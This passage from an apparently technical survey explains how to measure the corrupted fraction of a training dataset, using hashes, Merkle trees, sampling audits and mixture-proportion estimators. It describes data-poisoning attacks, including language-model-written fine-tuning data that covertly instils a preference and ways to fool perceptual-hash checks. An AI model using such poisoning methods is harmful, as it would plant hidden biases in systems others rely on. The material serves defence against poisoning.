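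Suppose a set of 10,000 road-sign pictures includes 100 stop signs in snow, and an attacker replaces 1% of the pictures. The corrupted fraction is 1% whether the pictures are picked at random or the attacker chooses them. Random picking replaces about one snowy stop sign on average, but an attacker who chooses can replace all 100, leaving no correctly labelled snowy stop signs in the training data.

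Huber's formula can't describe an attacker who chooses which clean records to corrupt. With a corrupted fraction *e* of 1%, the formula requires every kind of clean record to appear at least 99% as often as before, so snowy stop signs could become only slightly rarer.

Diakonikolas and Kane imagine an extreme case in which a source of numbers only ever repeats one value, the average of the whole distribution. With clean data, anyone can find the average by waiting for a repeat. If that value makes up a share *e* of the data, an attacker who can replace that share can delete every copy, removing all information about the average.

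How much it matters whether the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt depends on the learning problem. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared attackers who corrupt a random subset of the examples ("malicious noise") with attackers who see all the examples and pick the subset ("nasty noise"). They considered only algorithms that run in a reasonable time. If an algorithm has to work for any distribution of inputs, the two kinds of attacker are nearly equivalent. Anything learnable under malicious noise is also learnable under nasty noise at the same corruption rate, with an error higher by roughly that rate.

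When the distribution of inputs is fixed, the gap between the tolerable rates of malicious noise and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an algorithm can learn some problems despite a certain rate of malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm can learn them at a hundredth, or even a thousandth, of that rate of nasty noise. These problems were constructed for the proof, and many practical methods are probably less exposed. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input with opposite labels), the gap is at most about a factor of two.

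Seeing the data may be less of an advantage than it appears. The attacker on the road signs could have chosen the rule "replace every stop sign in snow" before seeing any pictures. Blanc and Valiant proved that attackers who see the sample are no more powerful than attackers who commit to their changes in advance, provided that the defender collects a larger sample and works with a random part of it. Their general bound on the size of that larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. They also describe the task of estimating how many distinct values a source produces. When there are up to a million possible values, an attacker who deletes records after seeing them raises the number of records needed for this task from about a thousand to about a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

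Corrupted fractions measured under different models are therefore hard to compare, but a rough conversion exists. Vallinayagam and colleagues asked how many records a test needs to decide which of two known distributions produced the data when an attacker has corrupted a share *e*. The attacker could add records, remove them or do both. Up to a constant factor, a test that withstands both additions and removals at rate *e* needs no more records than one that withstands only additions at rate 2*e*. The factor of two fits the way Levine and Feizi count an edit as a deletion plus an insertion.

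Vallinayagam and colleagues also constructed distributions for which a test designed for a slightly lower *e* than the true one does no better than guessing, however much data it gets. Allowing for a slightly higher *e* avoids this but can greatly increase the number of records required. These are worst cases, and the same work shows that sufficiently small errors, on the order of *e*², do little damage. But a defender who uses an estimate of *e* in such a test should treat that estimate as a range and plan for the upper end.

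### Hard cases

A harmlessly re-saved picture counts as altered but not as corrupted, and files on the web change often. Carlini and colleagues had copies of the pictures that the CC-3M dataset linked to in 2018, and they downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, and 1.8 million of those no longer matched their original hashes. The altered fraction was 62% of the pictures still online. The lost share, which counts both altered and missing pictures, was 67% of the original set.

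The researchers had also searched CC-3M for domains with more than ten pictures that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. They found one real case, in which a speculator had bought the domain and answered every request with an advertisement. The advertisements are useless as training data, and the speculator substituted them on purpose, but presumably to earn money from visitors rather than to influence a model. They belong in the altered fraction. They count as corrupted only if "adversary" means anyone who deliberately replaces content, not just someone trying to poison a model. The narrower meaning fits the definition of poisoning as an attack, and it excludes them.

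The altered and corrupted fractions need to be reported separately. Anyone with the original files can reproduce the 62%, but for most of the 1.8 million pictures, nobody has investigated who changed them or why. Publishing the 62% as a measure of poisoning would therefore raise a false alarm. A report of only "no known attacks" would leave out how many changed pictures remain unexamined.

Someone who buys an expired domain can replace a picture that a dataset links to. The new picture may be genuine and the caption may still accurately describe the old one, but the record is corrupted because the model learns from the pair. An audit therefore has to check both the picture and the caption. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these covered only the text of the address and the caption. A check against them would give an altered fraction of zero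 even if an attacker had replaced every picture.

An attacker can also give a genuine record more weight by copying it. Suppose they add 500 copies of one record to a dataset of 10,000 records. Levine and Feizi define a training set as a mathematical set, in which a repeated element counts once, so the copies don't change their measure. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which builds on their method, uses a multiset, in which every copy counts. The corrupted fraction is then 500 out of 10,500, or 4.8%. The multiset is better for measuring poisoning because ordinary training processes every copy. A defender using it has to compare how often each hash occurs in the two datasets, because all 500 copies have a hash that appears in the original list. Copies made by a faulty script count only towards the altered fraction.

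The altered fraction is little help in measuring corruption when somebody has rewritten the whole dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used prompts from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set with 52,000 records. They told a language model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to write short new answers, then discarded any that visibly referred to the target. The remaining answers look harmless. One, for example, explains an API as "A software intermediary." Yet models trained on these datasets came to favour the target. The researchers class the datasets as 100% poisoned because the attacker's model wrote every answer. They also made a clean control set with the same prompts and request for brevity, but no instruction to love a target. Compared with Alpaca's original answers, both sets would have an altered fraction close to 100%, but the corrupted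 fraction is 100% in the poisoned set and zero in the control.

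## Checking each record against a stored original

A short script can compare a suspect dataset with a trusted original or with a list of the original's hashes. It is harder to protect the hash list from attackers and to decide what to do with the records that have changed.

### Matching, hashing and counting

The defender first needs a key that identifies the same record in both versions, such as an ID or a row number. For a list of web images, the key can be each image's web address.

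The script then joins everything in a record that training will use, in a fixed order, and computes the SHA-256 hash. Changing even the case of one letter changes the hash, which begins with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The script therefore has to read files exactly as they are stored, because opening and re-saving a picture before hashing it will create false mismatches. The fields also need separators. Without them, record 12 with the label 3 and record 1 with the label 23 would both become "123".

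Looking up every key in both versions gives four possible results. These are the counts for the earlier example, in which an attacker edits 100 of 10,000 records, removes 300 and adds 200:

| Result | In the original | In the suspect dataset | Hashes | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | yes | yes | same | 9,600 |
| Mismatch | yes | yes | different | 100 |
| Absence | yes | no | – | 300 |
| Addition | no | yes | – | 200 |

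Matches, mismatches and absences have to add up to the size of the original (10,000), and matches, mismatches and additions have to add up to the size of the suspect dataset (9,900). If they don't, the script has a bug or some keys occur twice. The mismatches and additions together make up the altered fraction of 3.0% calculated earlier.

Comparing records by key also catches changes that a plain list of hashes can miss. Suppose the hashes cover only the pictures, and someone with access to the storage swaps two pictures, so that the caption "stop sign" now belongs to a picture of a speed-limit sign. The list contains the same hashes, but a comparison by key finds two mismatches.

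A better solution is to hash the picture and its caption together. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which concerns models trained on sound recordings, proposes a hash that covers each recording's ID, label, audio file and the features computed from the audio. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes one that covers the prompt, the answer, the source, the licence and a fingerprint of the preprocessing. The drawback of covering more fields is that correcting a typo in the licence field makes the whole record a mismatch. A defender who also stores a separate hash for each field can see which part changed.

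### One hash for a whole dataset

With a Merkle tree, the defender has to protect only one hash instead of a long list. To build the tree, the publisher hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until only one hash, called the root, is left. Eight records give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the root as a commitment to the dataset. Once publishers have released the root, they can't pass off a different dataset as the original unless they find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody has published such a pair.

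The tree also allows someone who holds only the root to check a single record. To check the third of eight records, the defender needs three hashes from someone who has the full tree: the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The defender then

1. hashes their own copy of record 3;
2. joins the result with the hash of record 4 and hashes the pair;
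3. joins that with the hash for records 1 and 2 and hashes again;
4. joins that with the hash for records 5 to 8, hashes once more and compares the result with the root.

Each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, gives the general number as

$$h = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

for *n* records, where the brackets mean rounding up. A dataset of 1,048,576 records (2 to the power of 20) therefore needs 20 hashes per check, which is 640 bytes. The full list of hashes would take up about 34 megabytes.

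The defender doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the 20 hashes, because a false one would give the wrong root. So a failed check could mean that the record has changed or that the supplier sent the wrong hashes.

*PrivaDE* puts different tags on record hashes and pair hashes so that nobody can present a joined pair of hashes as a record. It also includes each record's position in the hash so that nobody can reorder the records unnoticed. But including positions can inflate the count of altered records. If someone deletes the first record, every later record moves up one place and its hash changes, so a comparison by position would show the entire dataset as altered. A list of hashes by ID doesn't have this problem.

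The root alone can show that something has changed but not how much. Flipping a single label changes the root, so the trainer in *Poisoned Acoustics* recomputes it before loading any data and stops if it differs. To find the changed records, the defender needs the original's whole tree and can then compare the two trees from the top, skipping every branch whose hashes match. Finding one altered record among 1,048,576 takes 20 steps down the tree. When changes are scattered over most of the dataset, nearly every branch differs and the tree saves little work.

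### Two image collections, years later

Exact matching works well for files that nobody has a reason to change, but pictures on the web often change. Carlini and colleagues found that 1.8 million pictures in Conceptual Captions (the CC-3M dataset), or 62% of those still online, had changed. Only 1.1 million of the original 3.3 million still matched, so a developer who discarded every mismatch would keep a third of the dataset.

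To search these pictures for attacks, the researchers looked up each domain's last purchase date in the public register of domain names. When they judged changes by visual similarity, only the speculator's domain had both changed pictures and a new owner.

They then repeated the search with exact hashes, which added two more domains. Neither had changed owners. Each domain's registration had lapsed for a time, and the pictures differed only because someone had re-encoded them.

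The search therefore found no confirmed poisoning among the 1.8 million changed pictures. But it was designed to detect only attackers who became new owners of a website, so it would miss an attacker who broke into a site or had owned it from the start.

For LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million pictures, an exact comparison was impossible because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers had only the original embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model called CLIP computes from each picture. Similar pictures get similar lists. The usual measure of the similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

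$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when both lists point in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues counted a picture as modified if the similarity was below 0.99, and compared the November 2021 release with their own downloads from 2022:

| Download | Modified pictures | Share of the dataset | Domains with a modified picture (of 5.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 175 million | 43% | 4.1 million |
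| August 2022 | 183 million | 45% | 4.2 million |

Oddly, 175 million pictures changed in the first five months and only 8 million more in the next four. If websites replace pictures at a fairly steady rate, much of the first number may have another cause, such as a difference in how LAION and the researchers resized the pictures before computing the embeddings. The 43% is therefore a less reliable estimate of the altered share than the 62% for Conceptual Captions, which comes from comparing the files themselves.

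No domain in LAION-400M fitted the pattern of changed pictures and a new owner. The researchers also checked a few thousand domains by hand, including the 700 with the most modified pictures. Many still had their original owner or were up for sale, and none appeared malicious.

### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Since so many mismatches are harmless, one option is to compare perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash changes little, if at all, when a picture changes only slightly. One simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each cell is brighter than average. Two pictures count as the same if only a few of the resulting 64 bits differ. Re-saving or resizing a picture rarely changes many bits. COYO-700M, one of the image lists discussed earlier, comes with perceptual hashes.

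Many poisoned pictures also differ only slightly from the originals. The white square in Khan and Abusager's experiment was so small that it could change at most one or two bits in a coarse grid like this. A picture with that trigger could pass the check without any extra effort by the attacker.

Attackers who want to substitute an entirely different picture must also adjust it until its perceptual hash matches the original's. This is feasible because perceptual hashes, unlike SHA-256, are not designed to prevent such collisions. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but would not meaningfully prevent their attacks. Embeddings have the same weakness, since an attacker can also adjust a picture to produce a chosen embedding.

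A perceptual hash is still useful for sorting. Pictures that fail both the exact and the perceptual check have changed the most, so a reviewer might start with those. But the reviewer should also sample pictures that fail only the exact check, because small triggers and faint noise would be among them.

### How many records to inspect

When a dataset is too large to check in full, the defender can check a random sample. Nobody can look at 1.8 million pictures, and even hashing every record can be impractical if the suspect dataset takes up hundreds of terabytes on somebody else's servers.

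If a share *e* of the records is altered, a random draw misses them with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one altered record is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

For a 99% chance, (1 − *e*)ⁿ has to be at most 0.01, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1 - e)}$$

With *e* at 1%, the right-hand side is 458.2, so the defender needs 459 draws. The numbers grow quickly for smaller fractions:

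| Altered fraction | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00025% | 1.2 million | 1.84 million |

The last row corresponds to 1,000 replaced pictures in a collection of 400 million. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures for each of their targets. A small sample usually reveals widespread changes but will almost certainly miss a targeted attack, and even a few poisoned records can do harm.

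The size of the dataset hardly matters. The formula assumes that the same record can be drawn twice, and drawing different records each time is slightly more likely to catch an altered one. If 100 of 10,000 records are altered, a random sample of 459 different records has a 99.1% chance of including at least one of them, instead of 99.0%. It matters much more that the attacker can't predict the sample. An auditor who always checks the first 459 rows would miss any change further down, however large.

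Now suppose the auditor checks *n* records and finds that none has changed. The altered fraction could still be above zero, but a large one would have made this result unlikely. The usual 95% limit is the value of *e* at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1 - e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* when *e* is small. After 300 clean draws, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the dataset is altered, and after 459 draws, at most 0.65%. These are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true fraction may well be zero.

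A Merkle tree lets someone who holds only the root hash do such an audit with little data. For a dataset of 1,048,576 records, checking 459 of them takes 9,180 supplied hashes, or about 294 kilobytes, plus the records themselves.

Sampling is even more useful for judging whether changes are malicious. A record that matches the trusted original can't have been poisoned since the original was made, so the reviewer needs to look only at the mismatches and additions. If these make up a share *a* of the dataset and a random sample of *n* of them turns out to be harmless, then with 95% confidence

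$$\text{corrupted fraction} \lesssim a \times \frac{3}{n}$$

For Conceptual Captions, *a* is 62%. If a reviewer had checked 459 of the 1.8 million changed pictures and found nothing malicious, the limit would be about 0.4% of the pictures still online, or roughly 11,700 pictures. Hashing first helps more when fewer records have changed. If *a* were 1%, the same 459 inspections would give a limit of 0.0065%.

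A limit of 11,700 pictures would not rule out much. To bring it below 1,000, the reviewer would have to inspect about 5,400 pictures, which would take 15 hours at ten seconds each. That is reasonable for a dataset that many people use.

If the reviewer finds malicious pictures, the sample gives an estimate instead of a limit. Five in a sample of 500 would suggest that 1% of the changed pictures, or 18,000, are malicious. With so few examples, the 95% range is wide, from about 6,000 to 42,000.

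This limit assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned picture on sight. If they notice only half of them, the limit doubles. With clean-label poisoning they may notice almost none, which makes the limit useless. A full copy of the original helps because the reviewer can subtract one version from the other and look at what remains.

By the same arithmetic, the manual inspection of LAION-400M could rule out little. Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of domains they inspected, but suppose that 2,000 of them were a random sample of the 4.2 million with modified pictures. Finding no malicious domains in that sample would limit the malicious share to 0.15%, which still allows up to 6,300 malicious domains. The researchers sensibly included the 700 domains with the most modified pictures, since those give an attacker the most pictures to work with.

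### Published hashes that nobody checks

A published hash protects only the people who check it. Of the ten datasets originally in Carlini and colleagues' study, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already had cryptographic hashes of the pictures. Neither had an official download program, so people used scripts written by others. The researchers examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program.

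Users of the larger datasets mostly rely on one program, img2dataset, which accounted for about 75% of the requests the researchers logged. The researchers added an option to the program that verifies SHA-256 hashes, but users have to switch it on. It doesn't help if the publisher supplies no hashes or, as in one version of LAION-5B, hashes only the addresses and captions. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared also had no hashes for their contents.

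The study's academic reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it, and for good reason. Enforcing hashes on Conceptual Captions, for example, removes two thirds of the data. LAION-400M's maintainers made their new hashes optional because many users value a model's accuracy over its security.

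Since nobody saved LAION-400M's original files, the new hashes presumably come from a later download. They can reveal any change made since that download, but not a picture that an attacker replaced before it. A list of hashes should therefore include a date and identify the copy it describes.

### Official guidance

The NSA's *AI Data Security* sheet of May 2025 recommends that publishers attach a hash to every item and regularly download the data again to check for changes. They should remove altered items or flag them for review. Users should discard anything that fails the hash check at download.

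The NSA also recommends ways to protect data from insiders and intruders after it is downloaded. Users should digitally sign the dataset when it arrives. If they later crop or resize a picture permanently, they should store the new version as a separate entry with a record of the change, so the original remains available for comparison. They should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If verification fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database for modifications.

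These are sound rules for a company's own fine-tuning data, where mismatches should be rare and each one deserves an explanation. For web images, discarding every failure is safe but also removes harmless images, as Conceptual Captions shows. Regular checks by the publisher could reduce that loss, because the publisher can issue a new hash after confirming that a change is harmless. But a publisher who issues new hashes for a million pictures after a quick glance may add a poisoned picture to the trusted original.

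Newer guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by the NSA and agencies from six other countries, also warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication. It mentions methods that would track every change since a dataset's creation, but describes them as still in development.

The list of hashes needs protection too, because an attacker who can rewrite both the data and the list can make them match, and comparing them will then reveal no tampering. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests publishing the root hash in an append-only log, where nobody can replace it unnoticed. The NSA recommends digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers.

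That recommendation has become more urgent. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms but said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. A few days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA had asked operators of national security systems to list where they depend on digital signatures, among other things, and to move faster to the new standards.

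The announcement gives no particular reason to distrust SHA-256, and one of the post-quantum signature standards is built from hash functions. The older signatures on stored hash lists are a more likely concern. If an attacker learned to forge one, they could replace a dataset, its hashes and the signature together. Dataset owners can re-sign their lists under a newer standard while they still have good reason to believe the lists are genuine. They can also keep an offline copy of the 32-byte root, which doesn't depend on any signature.

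## Estimating the fraction from a clean reference sample

A defender who has only a reference sample can compare how often each kind of record occurs in the sample and in the suspect dataset, then calculate how much corruption would explain the difference. The result is usually a lower bound on the corrupted share.

### The smallest fraction that fits the data

In the contamination model introduced earlier, *F* = (1 − *e*)*H* + *eQ*, *H* describes the clean records, *Q* the attacker's records and *F* the mixture that the defender sees. Take any set *A* of possible records, such as all pictures labelled 7. The suspect dataset contains the clean ones plus any that the attacker added, so *F*(*A*) can't be lower than (1 − *e*)*H*(*A*). Dividing by *H*(*A*) gives

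$$1 - e \le \frac{F(A)}{H(A)}$$

If pictures labelled 7 make up 10% of the reference sample but only 9.5% of the suspect dataset, at most 95% of the suspect dataset can be clean. Every set gives a limit of this kind, and the set with the lowest ratio gives the strictest one:

$$e_{\min} = 1 - \min_{A:\ H(A)>0} \frac{F(A)}{H(A)}$$

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) explain in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that *F* can always be written as a mixture with exactly this clean share. A smaller *e* would contradict the data, but *e*<sub>min</sub> and every larger value fit. Statisticians call the problem mixture proportion estimation.

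The white-square attack described earlier is an easy case. The ratio is 95% for every digit except 0, so the labels alone give the correct corrupted fraction of 5%.

Other attacks are harder to measure. Suppose clean web pages from some source are 50% news, 30% forum posts and 20% product reviews, and an attacker's pages make up 10% of the suspect dataset. The estimate depends on what the attacker inserts (the three figures in each cell are for news, forum posts and reviews):

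| Attacker's pages | Suspect dataset | Ratio to clean share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 45%, 27%, 28% | 0.90, 0.90, 1.40 | 10% |
| 25%, 15%, 60% | 47.5%, 28.5%, 24% | 0.95, 0.95, 1.20 | 5% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0% |

The ratio for a combined category, such as "news or reviews", always lies between the ratios of its parts, so there is no need to check combinations.

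The true fraction is 10% in every row. In the second row, half of the attacker's pages are all reviews. The other half have the same mix of topics as clean data, so the calculation counts them as clean. In the last row, the attacker's pages have exactly the clean mix, so the estimate is zero.

The estimate is therefore

$$e_{\min} = e\,(1-\beta)$$

where β is the largest share of *Q* that could pass as clean data. It is 0, 50% and 100% in the three rows. For the attacker mentioned earlier, who hid 50 harmful records among 150 ordinary ones, β is at least 75%.

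The minimum also depends on the defender's choice of categories. The table counts a review with a hidden trigger the same as any other review. Sorting the pages by length, vocabulary and source as well can raise the minimum but never lower it, though measuring so many small categories takes more records.

### Irreducibility

The estimate equals the true fraction only if β is zero, meaning that *Q* can't be written as a mixture that includes *H*. Blanchard and colleagues then call *Q* irreducible with respect to *H*. The simplest case is when the attacker inserts no records of some kind found in the clean data, such as news in the first row of the table.

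The condition can hold even if the attacker's data contains every value found in clean data. Suppose some measurement of the clean records follows a bell curve, and the attacker's records follow the same curve shifted upwards. Very low values are then so much rarer among the attacker's records that β is zero. If the attacker's curve is also wider, β is above zero but falls quickly as the two averages move apart.

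A defender can't check irreducibility, because they have no separate sample of the attacker's records. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* and propose a way to reduce the error when irreducibility fails. They train a classifier to distinguish the reference sample from the suspect data, then move the suspect records that look most like clean ones into the reference sample and run an ordinary estimator on the regrouped data. In their illustration, where the true clean share is 50%, the standard method gives 70% without regrouping and 51% with it.

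A clean reference sample greatly improves the estimate, but the corrupted fraction remains ambiguous. The same clean and training distributions can fit a corrupted fraction of 30% or 50% equally well, so no method can tell from them alone which is right. For an audit, it is safer to publish the smallest fraction that fits and label it a minimum.

### How sampling error affects the estimate

The formula for *e*<sub>min</sub> assumes that the defender knows *F* and *H* exactly. With real samples, searching for the lowest ratio can produce an estimate that is far too high. Among thousands of narrow categories, one will probably contain three reference records and no suspect records by chance. Its ratio is zero, so the formula would imply that the whole dataset is corrupted.

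Blanchard and colleagues describe an estimator from earlier work that avoids this. It searches only sets of limited complexity, adds a margin for sampling error to the numerator of each ratio, and subtracts a margin from the denominator. The result is very likely to be at least the largest possible clean share, and it converges to that share as the samples grow.

The same earlier work proved that no estimator can converge at a fixed rate for every pair of distributions. To see why, suppose the clean values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's values follow one with an average of 1 and the same spread. If *e* is 10%, the lowest 8% of clean values give an estimate of 9%. To get 9.9%, the defender must use the lowest 0.005%, or about one clean record in 21,000, and needs enough of those records to measure a ratio.

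Convergence is faster if there is some kind of clean record that the attacker never produces. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}$$

for *m* reference records and *n* suspect ones. Going from 10,000 records in each sample to a million cuts this to about an eighth.

Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, give a lower confidence bound for the simpler case where each record is a single number and the defender knows the clean distribution exactly. They try out different values γ for the corrupted fraction. For each one, they subtract a share 1 − γ of the clean distribution from the data and treat what is left as the attacker's records. If γ is too small, they have subtracted more clean records than the dataset contains, and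 the remainder is negative in places. They find the nearest valid distribution and measure how far the remainder is from it. The bound is the smallest γ for which this distance could be due to chance:

$$\hat e_L = \min\left\{\gamma :\ \gamma\, d(\hat Q_\gamma, \check Q_\gamma) \le \frac{0.6792}{\sqrt n}\right\}$$

Here the first *Q* is the remainder, the second *Q* is the nearest valid distribution, *d* is the root-mean-square distance between them, and *n* is the number of suspect records. The constant 0.6792 gives 95% confidence when *n* is in the hundreds or more.

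If the data is clean, the bound is above zero only 5% of the time. In simulations with 1,000 or 5,000 records and a corrupted fraction between 1% and 10%, the bound was at or below the true value in 97% to 99% of the datasets, so it is a little more cautious than necessary. It requires no assumption about *Q*, because it holds for *e*<sub>min</sub> and the true fraction is never below *e*<sub>min</sub>.

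However, the bound often stays at zero when the corrupted fraction is small. Even in the easiest case for this method, where all the attacker's values lie beyond every clean value, a rough calculation shows that *e* must exceed about 1.2/√*n* before the bound rises above zero. That is 1.7% for 5,000 records and 0.12% for a million. To detect the 0.005% of LAION-400M that Carlini and colleagues altered in their experiment, the defender would need about 550 million records, more than the dataset contains. Methods that concentrate on unusual values can do better in this case, since even a few records stand out in a range where clean data never occurs.

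The fraction is even harder to estimate when the changes are subtle. In *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures*, Gadat, Kahn and colleagues (2016) studied a case that favors the defender, who knows the exact shape of the clean distribution and knows that the corrupted records follow the same shape, shifted by an unknown distance. Even then, for small shifts, the error in the estimated fraction grows with the inverse square of the distance, so an attacker who halves the shift quadruples the error. This result applies only when the corrupted fraction *e* times the squared shift is at least about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records. Ignoring constants, a million records would be enough for a corrupted fraction of 1% if the shift is at least 0.3 standard deviations, but a fraction of 0.1% would require a shift of at least 1 standard deviation.

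### A lower limit from a classifier

Real records are rarely single numbers, and nobody can search every set of possible images for the lowest ratio. The defender can instead train a classifier to distinguish reference records from suspect ones. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can't do better than chance on new records.

Its accuracy gives a limit on *e*. Let *R* be the set of records that the classifier labels as suspect. It is right about a share *F*(*R*) of the suspect records and a share 1 − *H*(*R*) of the reference records. The average of these two shares is its balanced accuracy *a*, so

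$$2a - 1 = F(R) - H(R) = e\,\big(Q(R) - H(R)\big) \le e$$

A balanced accuracy of 52% therefore means that at least 4% of the suspect dataset is corrupted, before any allowance for sampling error.

The classifier limit is weaker than *e*<sub>min</sub>. In the second row of the web-page table, the best possible classifier labels every review as suspect. It correctly labels 24% of the suspect pages and 80% of the reference pages, for a balanced accuracy of 52%. This gives a classifier limit of 4%, while the ratio method gives 5% and the true fraction is 10%. Even in the first row, where the ratio method recovers the true 10%, the classifier limit is only 8%. The classifier limit is lower because labeling clean reviews as suspect reduces the classifier's accuracy, whereas the ratio method can use news and forum posts alone.

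The largest value of *F*(*R*) − *H*(*R*) over all sets is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is also the share of one distribution that someone would have to change to turn it into the other. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, show how to allow for sampling error. If the classifier is right about a share *a*<sub>H</sub> of *m* reference records and a share *a*<sub>F</sub> of *n* suspect records, the limit at 95% confidence is approximately

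$$e \ge a_H + a_F - 1 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a_H(1-a_H)}{m} + \frac{a_F(1-a_F)}{n}}$$

For the classifier with 52% accuracy, using 10,000 test records from each sample reduces the limit from 4% to 3.0%. With 1,000 from each, the limit is 1.0%, and with 500 it is zero. The test records must be kept out of training, because a large model can memorise which sample each training record came from and reach nearly 100% accuracy on those records even when the two sources are identical.

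Classifiers usually give each record a score between 0 and 1 and label it suspect if the score is above 0.5. That cut-off can hide a small amount of corruption. Michel and Näf simulated 10,000 clean records of 12 numbers each and 10,000 suspect records, 1% of which came from a distribution with two of the numbers shifted by three standard deviations. At a cut-off of 0.5, their random forest labelled 4,850 suspect records and 4,879 reference records as suspect, so it seemed unable to tell the two samples apart. At 0.7, it labelled 75 suspect records and 13 reference records as suspect.

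At the lower cut-off, the classifier did no better than chance on thousands of ordinary records, and random variation among them hid the hundred or so shifted ones. Picking the best cut-off after seeing the results would exaggerate the difference, so Michel and Näf also derived a bound that accounts for this choice. That bound gave 0.22%, while the fixed cut-off gave zero. The true fraction was 1%.

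### Using the scores to estimate the clean share

The scores can also replace the search for the lowest ratio. In *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Lin and Long (2018) proved that reducing each record to the score of an ideal classifier leaves *e*<sub>min</sub> unchanged. This works because the ideal score depends only on the ratio the defender is looking for, which is how common a record is in clean data relative to the suspect data. They then applied Patra and Sen's estimator to the scores, using a clean sample in place of a known distribution. They proved that the estimate converges to *e*<sub>min</sub> if the classifier approaches the ideal one, but their proof doesn't extend the 95% guarantee to this case.

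Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a method for large neural networks in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*. It relies on the records that the classifier is most confident are clean:

1. Train a classifier on part of both samples, with high scores meaning "looks like the reference sample".
2. Score the remaining records.
3. For each possible threshold, divide the share of suspect records above it by the share of reference records above it.
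4. Choose the threshold at which this ratio plus a margin for sampling error is lowest, and report the ratio there as the clean share.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 reference records score above the chosen threshold, but only 1,800 of 10,000 suspect records do. The ratio is 0.9, so the estimated corrupted fraction is 10%. If none of the attacker's records score that high, this estimate converges to the true fraction. If some do, they raise the ratio and make the estimate too low.

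The margin keeps the method from choosing a threshold that only a few records exceed, where the ratio would be mostly noise. In the example, chance alone could still move the result by about 5 percentage points either way at a fixed threshold. The formal guarantee allows a larger error, about 14 points at 95% confidence, because it has to cover every threshold at once.

Garg and colleagues improved the classifier by repeating the process. After each estimate, they removed the estimated number of clean records from the suspect training data, choosing the ones with the highest scores, and trained further on the rest. They tested both versions on mixtures in which half of the suspect records came from the reference class. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

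| Reference class and other class | Single estimate | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative film reviews | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Digits 0–4 and digits 5–9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Five kinds of object and five others, in photographs | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Two kinds of animal (cats and dogs) | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The single estimates had an advantage because the researchers stopped training at the point that gave the best results on correctly labelled data, which a real defender does not have.

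An error of 2 or 3 percentage points is small when the true share is 50%, but it makes the method useless for finding a corrupted fraction of 0.5%. Garg and colleagues also varied the proportions, but for the photographs and film reviews they left out mixtures consisting mostly of the reference class because every method they compared gave trivial estimates there. A poisoned dataset is usually that kind of mixture. The classes in these tests also differ much more than a picture differs from a copy with a small white square added, although a classifier may easily learn a square that always looks the same.

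### Wrong labels

If an attacker changed only the labels, the defender can estimate the damage more directly. They draw a random sample of the suspect records, have reliable people label them again without seeing the existing labels, and count the disagreements. Suppose they do this for 1,000 pictures of road signs:

| True sign | Labelled "stop" | Labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
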